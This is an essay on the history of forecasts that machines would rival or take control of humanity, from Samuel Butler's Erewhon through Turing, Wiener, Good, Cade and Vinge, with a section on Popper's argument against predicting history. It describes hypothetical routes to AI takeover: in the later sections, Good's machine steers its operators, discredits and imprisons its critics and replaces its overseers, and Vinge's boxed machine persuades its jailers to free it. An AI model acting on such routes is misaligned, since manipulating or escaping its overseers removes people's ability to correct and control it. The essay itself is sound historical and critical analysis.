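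He also wrote that more and more people were working as "slaves" to machines. This confuses tending something with obeying it. A sheep farmer may get up in the night for his flock, but he still decides which animals to sell. Butler had played with this confusion before. In a doctoral thesis on his prose, *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, Kerrigan (2011) mentions a passage in Butler's book about settler life that reverses who was in control on a sheep run.

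### Kind masters and a war on machines

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. He wrote that they would feel no envy, greed or guilt, and that people would look up to them as better than the wisest human. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live more comfortably than they do in their present "wild state." He wrote that people on the whole treat their animals kindly, and that the human taste for meat has made animals happier. Machines would have even more reason to be kind, since they can't eat people and would need them to fuel and repair machines and help produce new ones.

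So machines would be kind to people only while they needed them, and Butler contradicted himself about whether that need would last. He first wrote that the birth of new machines would always remain in human hands. A little later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, because people had an interest in giving them some. If that happened, people would lose their protection. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about economies and governments.

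After this reassurance, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He said people should destroy every one of them at once and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people were enslaved and had accepted it.

This ending undermines his claim that no philosophic person could doubt the outcome, because machine supremacy is avoidable if people can still destroy the machines. Butler concludes that if they can't, it has already begun, but depending on something doesn't put it in charge. People in 1863 couldn't have given up wheat without mass starvation, but wheat didn't rule them. A better test is what happened when people did attack machines, as the Luddites did, and it was soldiers who defeated them rather than the looms.

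### Limbs instead of rivals

On July 29, 1865, the same newspaper published Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria," which roughly means "drunken meditation." Butler, who had returned to England, mailed the article to Christchurch. He presented it as a vision that came to him over late-night whisky, and left readers to work out which parts were true. He wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as living creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind," as "a previous correspondent of this paper" had done. That correspondent was Butler himself, and he had criticized his own work in the newspaper before. In early 1863, he joined an argument there over a dialogue he had written about Darwin, writing as a different character and attacking the dialogue.

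His new theory was that machines are extra limbs. On this view, an ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and people have been adding to their bodies ever since. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler accepted that machines change people in return, and he wrote that his readers were children of the plough, the spade, the ship and the printing press.

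The 1865 article treats machines as limbs of the people who own them. Limbs don't compete with their owner, so power passes to the people who own the most machines, not to the machines themselves as in the 1863 letter. Butler thought the rich and the poor now differed more in their physical equipment than the peoples of different continents did. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. This theory still allows for machines becoming extremely capable.

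The comparison with limbs has a weakness too. Butler had predicted machines that regulate themselves, and a hand doesn't choose what to pick up. He could have answered that a heart regulates itself and nobody thinks it rules the body. But a heart can't work away from its owner, as a machine running a factory can.

However, Butler went back to the takeover theory and expanded it after rejecting it in "Lucubratio Ebria." On July 1, 1865, a London journal called the *Reasoner* published "The Mechanical Creation," his longer version of the 1863 letter. It came out four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria," but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wrote it later.

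### The scholar of Erewhon

The fullest version of the theory is in Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveler who reaches a country without machinery. He learns that about five hundred years earlier, a scholar's treatise persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machines, and that half the population reportedly died in the civil war that followed. The traveler translates the treatise for the reader.

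In the first of the three chapters that contain *The Book of the Machines*, the scholar explains that he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He first argues that people shouldn't be sure machines will never be conscious, because anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have declared that nothing conscious could ever come from it. This is a fair reply to someone who says machine consciousness is impossible, but it gives no reason to think it likely, since the same reasoning would apply to rocks. The scholar also has a lower opinion of machines' characters than Butler had expressed in 1863, and doubts that it will ever be safe to trust their moral sense.

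He argues that machines could reproduce with human help, just as red clover needs bumblebees to pollinate it. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He adds that a steam engine doesn't have to be produced by another steam engine. He compares a complicated machine to a city, in which specialists produce each part and others put the parts together.

Butler then has the scholar address the objection that Butler had ignored in 1863. The scholar's critics say that machines exist only because they serve people, and that people discard any machine that stops being useful. The scholar replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." People compete with one another, and anyone who fails to adopt and improve the best machines falls behind. Each person gains by using machines, but people collectively become unable to give them up. He argues that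 steam power has let the population grow so much that suddenly taking it away would be like doubling the population with no extra food.

This comes close to the modern argument from delegation, and it improves on the 1863 letter by explaining how people could lose control even if every machine did what they wanted. But it makes a stronger case that people would depend on machines than that machines would rule them. A mill owner who must buy a better loom or go bankrupt has lost some of his freedom to his competitors, but the loom does not decide what he weaves.

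The scholar has a similar problem when he argues that people have no more free will than engines. He admits that a train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but says the driver pleases to stop only where others have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth. That may be true, but those others are the driver's employers, not the engine.

Other Erewhonians are content with the future the scholar describes. They argue that the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, that machines will look after people who remain useful to them, and that the change will hardly come in ten thousand years, "or ten times that." The scholar quotes these people to reject them, but he too thinks in tens of thousands of years. He rejects them, strangely, because he can't bear to believe that anything will replace the human race, any more than he can bear to believe that his remotest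 ancestors weren't human. Butler accepted evolution, so he knew that humans did have non-human ancestors.

The scholar wants to destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years, because people without any tools would die out within six weeks. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after arguing for several years over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen liked. One man writes a serious reply, using Butler's limb theory of 1865. He worries mainly that machines will make people so equal in strength that the weak will survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body withers away. Most Erewhonians think the scholar wins the argument, but Butler doesn't present them as good judges. In a chapter he added in 1901, the traveler describes them as quick to sacrifice common sense to logic, and says they cut their own throats by destroying the machines.

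### What Butler told Darwin

*Erewhon* came out at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers took its chapters on machines as an attempt to ridicule Darwin's theory. Butler wrote to Darwin on May 11 to explain himself, in a letter the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory." He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning," and had later put it in the novel to show how easily someone can defend an absurd idea with some ingenuity, some distortion and a departure from scientific method.

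Samuel Butler told Darwin that he had been thinking of *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, a bishop. According to the editors' notes to the letter, the bishop compared the principles of God's government in the Bible with those at work in nature, as part of an argument that God created both. The satire would work by imitating this kind of reasoning. A reader who laughs at the conclusion that a steam engine is a kind of animal because it takes in fuel and air might look harder at what the bishop concluded from a resemblance.

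Butler told Darwin he had hidden his target because the novel was already as unorthodox as he dared to make it, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were funnier without one. That summer, in the preface to the second edition, Butler publicly denied any wish to laugh at Darwin. He added that he was surprised no reviewer had guessed which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at, but he still didn't name it.

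Taken literally, Butler's denial rejects only the idea that machines are about to take over, which he had never claimed. In 1863 he had expected machine supremacy "in the course of ages," and nobody in Erewhon expects it soon. He was probably exaggerating to make the theory sound sillier, but someone could find an imminent takeover absurd and still believe that machines will eventually take over.

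### Whether he was placating Darwin

Butler had good reasons to tell Darwin what he wanted to hear. He admired Darwin, he had sent him a copy of the novel, and Darwin had been a friend of Butler's father since their school days. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, reports the explanation with the dry comment "at least so he tells Darwin." Allen argues that a satirist who expects readers to miss his point is writing in the wrong genre. Allen also cites Butler's statement in an 1887 book that all his other work on biology had developed from the chapter on machines, although he hadn't fully known what he was driving at when he wrote it.

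Butler's claim that his target was the bishop is also suspiciously convenient, because an author who uses Darwin's theory to reach an absurd conclusion will seem to be attacking the theory unless he can name another target. And by his own account, Butler had the bishop in mind when he wrote the novel, so the *Analogy* doesn't explain why he wrote the 1863 letter.

But Butler made similar statements when he had no reason to please Darwin. He had called the takeover theory a mistake in 1865, seven years before any reviewer accused him of mocking evolution. By 1880 he had turned against Darwin and was accusing him in print of slighting earlier evolutionists. Kerrigan quotes Butler's book of that year, *Unconscious Memory*, where he recalled "plenty of amusement" in the 1863 theory but said he had believed more in the limb theory. He had given limbs only a couple of pages in *Erewhon* because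 he had lost his copy of the article and the other view was more amusing. If he had disowned the takeover theory only to placate Darwin, he could have reclaimed it then. He misdated the article on limbs, placing it a few days or weeks after the 1863 letter instead of two years, but he is unlikely to have forgotten which theory he believed.

Butler's other work and his conduct also fit the disclaimer. Kerrigan finds nothing in that work to suggest that he was hostile to machines. In December 1863, half a year after calling for their destruction, Butler was a passenger on the first locomotive to run in New Zealand.

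He also had a habit of arguing solemnly for things he didn't believe. In 1873 he published *The Fair Haven*, a supposed defense of Christ's Resurrection by a devout author he had invented, and filled it with passages from his own pamphlet against the Resurrection. The *Rock*, a conservative church paper, called the book's proofs "masterly and convincing." The novelist E. M. Forster admired this side of Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that Forster described Butler's technique as "muddling up the actual and the impossible." The confident tone of the 1863 letter is therefore a poor guide to what Butler thought.

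Still, the letter was more than a joke. Kerrigan calls it a light-hearted thought experiment, and Butler's recollections of 1880 support that. He had been wondering whether life was anything more than very complicated mechanism. A cat, he reasoned, will pounce on a clockwork mouse that runs a few yards, and if the toy could also stop, start again, and seem to eat and wash its face, it might fool people too. Butler asked whether a machine that responded suitably to every situation would differ at all from a living thing. If people were machines of that kind, he saw no reason why other machines shouldn't become as complicated.

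The idea Allen thinks Butler took seriously is that there is no sharp line between living things and machines. This doesn't predict that machines will rule, since something can be alive without ruling anything. *Babbage Meets Darwin* goes further and assumes that the arguments in *Erewhon* represent Butler's own thinking. But Butler gave the Erewhonians two rival theories, that machines replace people and that machines are part of people, and he can't have expected both.

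### What a joke can prove

Butler's sincerity has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound. The argument in his 1863 letter fails because he never shows why capable machines would end up in charge. The Erewhonian scholar's argument from competition is better.

Butler's sincerity matters because he had foresight only if he expected the outcome. Suppose that, before reading the letter, someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a clever young satirist seriously expects machines to rule. If a believer is three times as likely as a joker to write such a letter, reading it should raise the chance to about 14%. In 1880, Butler wrote that he had put more faith in a different theory. If a believer is only a quarter as likely as a joker to write that, the chance falls to about 4%, slightly lower than where it started. These figures are invented, but anyone who counts the letter as evidence of what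 Butler believed has to count his later statements too.

Butler's remark to Darwin about plausibility is a further reason for caution. He argued from one analogy that machines would rule people and from another that the same machines were part of people, and he made both arguments sound convincing. To choose between them, he needed to know what happens when people and machines conflict, and the machines of 1863 were too simple to show this.

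Butler has a better claim to have foreseen capable machines. Looking back in 1880, he repeated his question of why machines shouldn't become as complicated as people, and he didn't take it back. He was also right that machines often shrink as they improve, which he had inferred from watches and extinct reptiles. But he never said when machines would match people, and the only periods mentioned in the Erewhonian debate are ten thousand years or more.

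## What scientists and writers foresaw from the 1860s to 1993

Butler had little more than steam engines and watches to reason from. Over the next 130 years other people, some of whom had designed or programmed computers, imagined machines that would rival, replace or merge with human beings. Most were more serious than Butler, though not always about everything they wrote. Turing was clearly serious about his forecasts of what machines would be able to do, but it is much less clear that he expected machines to take control.

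### Four visions from before the computer

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine to a debating society in Cambridge. Its brain would consist of wheels joined by bands, and the band between two wheels would tighten whenever they moved at the same time. The machine would therefore learn to associate things that happened together, and it could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Taylor and Dorin quote his suggestion that such machines might make others like themselves, with slight variations, so that natural selection would operate among them. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind was mechanical, and he did not predict whether machines would rule. His method closely resembles that of today's neural networks, which also learn by strengthening and weakening connections, although their connections are numbers.

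George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes an ironic dialogue about machines that reproduce and evolve, put people out of work and leave human minds and bodies to waste away. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot," is more specific about how machines could come to dominate. A factory makes artificial workers because they are cheaper than people. One of its scientists gives some of them human feelings such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans have only the secret formula for making more robots left to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin find that Čapek is the only early writer to examine closely whether people could control how machines multiply.

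In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal tried to predict the future. He expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with synthetic parts, and called normal man "an evolutionary dead end." He also expected people to create artificial life, but to keep it for their own purposes and let it evolve freely only in experiments. He thought humanity might split in two, with one branch pursuing technology and the other returning to nature. None of these four writers gave a date by which their predictions could be tested. Bernal, the most clearly serious of them, expected people to become partly mechanical and stay in charge.

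### Turing's dates

Alan Turing had already designed a computer when he began to make forecasts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

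He thought the machine would need storage for about a billion binary digits. Estimates for the human brain ranged from ten billion to a million billion. Turing favored the low end and believed that people used only a small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking. He then considered how long it would take to write that much program. He could produce about a thousand digits a day himself, so sixty people working for fifty years might manage it:

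60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion

This assumed that everyone worked steadily and discarded nothing, and Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested building a simple machine that resembled a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view, and that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

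In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published a close equivalent of Turing's test. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character, so they were right in only 27% of those games. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given similar instructions, 56% of the time. Both models easily met Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he had predicted.

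His estimate for storage was much less accurate. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 trillion binary digits, or 6,500 times his estimate. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly a billion binary digits of working memory, so the hardware he asked for arrived on time, but nobody knew how to make it hold a conversation.

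People often quote 2000 as Turing's date for thinking machines, but he gave several dates for different things:

| When he said it | What he predicted | By when | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Average interrogators choose correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Came true in the 2020s |
| May 1951 | It is extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's | The end of the century | Came true later, for short conversations |
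| May 1951 | Machines surpass people in intelligence, if they ever do | Almost certainly within a thousand years | Still open |
| January 1952 | A machine has a chance in a test with no questions barred | At least a hundred years | Probably too cautious |

IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* cites Turing's 1952 remark to argue that it is a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The second row of the table, from *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), complicates this. There, Turing imagines something like an oral exam conducted by typewriter. He may have thought an exam would be easier than unlimited questioning, or become more cautious in the eight months between the two broadcasts. The 1952 forecast now looks too cautious because the San Diego participants could ask whatever they liked, though an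 expert with several hours might still catch the machine.

Other people with the same evidence disagreed with Turing. The mathematicians Douglas Hartree and Max Newman spoke in the same radio series, and all three discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Hartree agreed with her. Newman had doubts, because a fairly short program could already do things its programmer couldn't predict. Turing rejected the usual reading of her remark, arguing that people can give a machine orders without knowing the consequences. In 1946 Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of the laboratory where Turing then worked, had told *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought."

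### How seriously Turing meant it

Turing discussed machines in control in two 1951 talks that don't quite agree. In the first, he considered that people might keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments," but said that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. He gave the second, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on a BBC discussion program in Manchester. He asked listeners to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He argued that such machines would soon outstrip people because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control," as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

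Turing's argument that cleverer machines would take control is as weak as the one in Butler's letter, since being immortal and able to converse well wouldn't give machines authority. Some scholars think Turing was only joking. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called these passages "comic-strip stuff." But Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads them as serious satire of intellectuals who believed that machines would take over other people's work but never their own.

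The best evidence for this is a lecture Turing gave in 1947. He predicted that the "masters" who planned a computer's work would risk losing their jobs to it. They might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. Gonçalves finds the same theme in Turing's writing or talks from every year between 1947 and 1951, so it is unlikely to have been a passing joke. A friend of Turing's also remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled."

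Gonçalves also argues that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly, because individuals would own and teach them. The evidence for this is thinner, and part of it is Newman's memory of Turing imagining proud owners who repeat the funny things their machines said that morning. But Gonçalves is persuasive that Turing sincerely believed in the machines themselves. It is less clear that Turing sincerely believed his remark about control, because it starts from a supposition and relies on a satirical novel.

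Turing joked that intellectuals were probably wrong to fear unemployment, because they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say." A computer can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true now have a job much like the one he described.

### Wiener on machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work. He thought the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, unless a war or political upheaval intervened. But the number of US factory jobs kept rising, with interruptions, until 1979. It has since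 fallen by about a third, partly because of automation.

His argument of 1960 has held up better. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine that learns can develop strategies its programmers never foresaw, and that it acts far faster than they do. Although they can in principle criticize its decisions, they may do so only after the damage is done. He was answering people who thought a machine could never get out of hand because its makers could always understand and correct it. If a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and a supervisor needs one minute to spot a mistake, the machine makes another 60,000 decisions before the supervisor spots it.

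So people have to get the machine's purpose right before they start it. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart," even national survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because the broom keeps fetching it.

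On May 6, 2010, fifty years to the day after the article appeared, automated trading helped to send US share prices plunging and then back up within about half an hour. No person could have reacted in time, but an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. The crash supports Wiener's point about speed, although the trading programs mostly followed fixed rules rather than strategies they had learned. It isn't evidence of machine dominance, because people owned the programs and rewrote the trading rules afterward. Wiener was describing how people could lose control of a particular action, which can happen many times while people still run the world.

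### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War and later joined him at Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes the first version of Good's best-known argument, from 1959. Good argued that once people have a machine good enough at designing machines, they can set it to design a better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur." People would no longer need to work, and the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

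In 1965 Good made the argument more precise. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuits, which was a good guess about method when many researchers preferred to program explicit rules.

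Good wrote "clearly," but his conclusion depends on a condition that two earlier thinkers had noticed in related problems. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while above it the process can "become explosive." The next year Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, where the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away if the pile is small and grows if it is big enough. He thought most minds are like the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply.

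The same arithmetic applies to machines that design machines. Suppose that the first machine improves on its own design by 10 points on some scale of ability, and that each later improvement is *r* times as large as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the improvements add up to:

total improvement = 10 / (1 − r)

With an *r* of 0.8, the total never exceeds 50 points, however many generations of machines there are, but with an *r* of 1.1 it grows without limit. The outcome depends on whether the designers improve faster than the next design gets harder, and Good offered no way to estimate that.

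AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so the process that Good described has begun in a weak form. METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons has also fallen, from about seven months to about four. The start of an intelligence explosion would produce such a speedup, but an influx of money and chips into the industry would produce a similar one.

In 1970 Good called for an association to study the subject. He argued that even if there was only a small chance of ultraintelligent machines coming soon, the consequences would be so enormous that people should start thinking about them. He hoped they would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Researchers took up some of these questions at a meeting on Lake Como in 1972, but organizations devoted to them appeared only around 2000.

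Good also explained why people couldn't rely on Turing's suggestion, made in one of his talks, of cutting the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. People would approve most of these steps, and the machine would need force only at the end. Good concluded that people should pay attention to a machine's motives, "just as we should with politicians." He was partly joking, but his account of how control might pass to machines is more detailed than anything in Butler or Turing.

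### Cade and the pressure of rivals

In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade, whom lukeprog quotes at length, argued that rivalry between nations would lead governments to hand over their decisions to machines. Building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and the country that built it would want its help with national policy. The machine would give worse advice if the government limited its information, but without limits the government would in effect surrender control of the nation to the machine's judgment. Yet somebody would build one, because a country led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the rest. The major nations would then have to choose between adopting "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by countries that already had them, until a single authority ruled the Earth.

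Cade gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future." His argument is weakest in moving from information to control, because a government can show an adviser every secret it has and still reject the advice. His argument also requires that a government that sometimes rejected the advice would lose to one that always followed it. He was also wrong, so far, about who would make the effort, since private companies built today's leading models.

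Two years earlier Gilbert Burck, a writer for *Fortune*, had expected competition to punish companies that handed their decisions to machines, whereas Cade expected it to reward them. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, quotes Burck's warning that nothing would make a company "more vulnerable to smart competitors" than leaving its judgments to a machine. Both could be right at different times, Burck while machines have worse judgment than good managers, and Cade if machines ever become better judges. METR's finding that models are weak where success depends on judgment suggests that Burck's warning still applies to many large decisions.

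Burck also predicted that within about twenty years computers would write popular tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters. Kahn notes that Burck's estimate was off by at least a factor of three.

### Vinge's thirty years

In 1993, ten years after calling the Singularity inevitable, Vinge presented a fuller case at a NASA conference. Fisher and Severini identify three mechanisms in it: a constant acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion like Good's, and people's desire for competitive advantage. Only the third was new to Vinge's argument, though it resembles Cade's, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that people had "very little choice" about building intelligent machines if their culture was to remain viable.

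This time Vinge gave a date, writing that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in any general sense. In late 2026 machines are better than almost anyone at proving theorems, but people still do better at other intellectual work, so the first half of the forecast looks much closer to correct than it did in 2023. Vinge's phrase "technological means" makes it hard to score exactly, because someone could argue that the necessary chips and methods existed before anyone used them well. His outer limit of 2030 hasn't passed. The second half, about the end of the human era, is undecided.

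Vinge also argued that people couldn't keep such a machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would have a year to prepare for every half minute of the jailers' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. This works only if the jailers take the advice. Like Good's story about the operators, it is a prediction about persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

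### How the forecasts compare with 2026

| Forecaster | Machine ability | Method | Timing | Effect on work | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Right about conversation | Right that machines would learn, far too low on storage | About 25 years too early | Right that intellectual jobs would be exposed too | Not yet decided |
| Wiener | Right that machines would surprise their programmers | Right that they would learn | Decades too early on factories | Too abrupt | Not yet decided |
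| Good | Right for some intellectual activities, not all | Right about artificial neural networks | Missed the twentieth century | People still need to work | Not yet decided |
| Cade | Partly right | None given | No date | None given | Not yet decided |
| Vinge | Right for some activities | Several routes, so hard to miss | Missed 2023 on a strict reading, 2030 still open | None that can be scored | Not yet decided |

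These people predicted what machines would be able to do more accurately than when, and most of their dates were too early. But the table makes forecasters as a group look more accurate than they were, because lukeprog set out to collect important new ideas about AI as a danger. The list therefore leaves out people who predicted that nothing much would happen, as well as confident forecasts that failed within a few years, such as those of the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

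### The part that text would play

None of these forecasters described the method that produced today's language models, which is to train a network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. The ingredients existed at the time. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon published experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English passage, but he wanted to measure how predictable English is, not to build a mind.

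Turing nearly saw the need for something like this. He pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning a poem by guessing, who would be very sore by the end if every wrong guess brought a blow. He therefore proposed also giving the machine orders in a symbolic language. He worked out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fill about two billion binary digits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on around 15 trillion pieces of words, which by the same measure is roughly 240,000 *Britannicas*, more than any teacher could have supplied.

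The omission matters for control as well as for ability. Gonçalves points out that Turing's machines would have developed through their own individual experience, not from a gigantic database of everyone's. A person might have taught one at home, whereas only a few organizations can afford to train a leading model today. The older writers also tended to imagine machines without feelings, such as Cade's mechanical minister, a "superior, unemotional intelligence." A model that has learned from human writing can flatter people, console them and play a character, which is how GPT-4.5 passed for a person. Someone planning safeguards from these forecasts in 1993 would have prepared for a machine that seemed less emotional and was perhaps easier to distrust.

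### Who had read whom

Many of the nine forecasters, from Marshall to Vinge, were connected, and several of the connections lead back to Butler, so their forecasts were not nine separate judgments.

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) depicts people who live underground and depend on a vast machine for everything until it breaks down. Forster later acknowledged Butler's influence on his work. Butler thought Eliot had copied *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin consider the truth more complicated. A character in Eliot's dialogue explains the origin of these ideas by saying that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs."

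Turing's mother remembered that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon*. The bibliography of Turing (1950) lists the novel's three chapters on machines, but dates the book to 1865 instead of 1872. Nicholas Furbank, one of Turing's closest friends, published a book about Butler in 1948, the year he and Turing met. The quotation from Turing's talk in lukeprog's timeline stops just before Turing names Butler and *Erewhon* as the source of the takeover idea, so a reader could easily miss the connection. Wiener also mentions Butler in his 1960 article.

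Good had worked with Turing. In 1993, Vinge quoted Good and a remark by von Neumann that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Similar ideas may have a common cause even where nobody has documented a direct link. Within a few years of the first atomic bombs, von Neumann and Turing both wrote of a critical size beyond which a process explodes. Marshall may be the most independent of the nine, but he and Butler both started from Darwin's ideas.

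Statisticians have a formula for how much such connections reduce the value of a crowd. If *n* people make equally reliable judgments, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their judgments is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine people, the answer is about 3.5 if the correlation is 0.2 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody can measure the true correlation for these nine, who weren't answering exactly the same question.

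Their forecasts of ability are probably less correlated than their forecasts of dominance. Turing had reasons independent of Butler to think that computers could become intelligent. He had proved in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation that another machine could, and by 1950 he had a working computer at Manchester to experiment on. Good had his own theory of how networks of nerve cells might think. But Turing supported the claim that machines would take control with only two sentences, about machines that would not die and could talk to each other, and a reference to Butler's *Erewhon*.

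## Could anyone have known? Reasoned forecast or lucky guess

Turing had much better reasons for his forecasts of what machines would be able to do than for his remark that they would take control. If machines take control one day, that remark will have been little more than a lucky guess. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that large predictions about history could never be more than guesses.

### Popper's argument

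Popper made his case in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant any theory that claims to predict the future of society from laws or patterns in its past, and Marxism was his main example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the core of the argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
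3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to physics. His argument depends mainly on its second premise, that we cannot predict what we will later discover, which he found convincing in itself. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could have explained in 1863 how a transistor works would already have known the physics. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food.

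Popper also argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He added that people confuse trends with laws, and he named technical progress as a trend that had misled them. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. This is a good objection to Adams and Kurzweil, who both called their curves laws.

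Popper's argument is narrower than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that it rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it, and he accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion has that form, because he described what would follow if people built a machine good enough at designing machines.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a flaw in the second premise. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, by definition nobody knows it now, but someone could still correctly predict what people will come to accept. The article also mentions a simpler reply, that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. They expected that somebody would find out.

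### The endpoint without the path

A spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. Vinge similarly said he was surer of the Singularity than of the process that would produce it. If this kind of prediction is possible, Popper's argument doesn't show that capable machines were unforeseeable.

A forecaster can reasonably predict an outcome without knowing the path to it only when she has a reason that covers all the likely paths. One reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, gives the example of a pinball. Someone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table without tracing its path, because from almost any point the ball can reach, it will go on rolling downward.

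In 1863, a forecast of capable machines would have rested on the rule that at each stage somebody profits from making machines do a little more of what people do, and Butler relied on it. But a technology can stall when the next improvement would cost more than it would earn. AI research slowed in this way in the 1970s, when governments cut its funding. Nobody in 1863 could have ruled out a much longer delay.

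No comparable rule leads to machine dominance. The owner of a machine usually gains by making it more capable, but loses by giving up control of it. Competition might force owners to give up control anyway, as Cade thought, but that claim needs its own argument.

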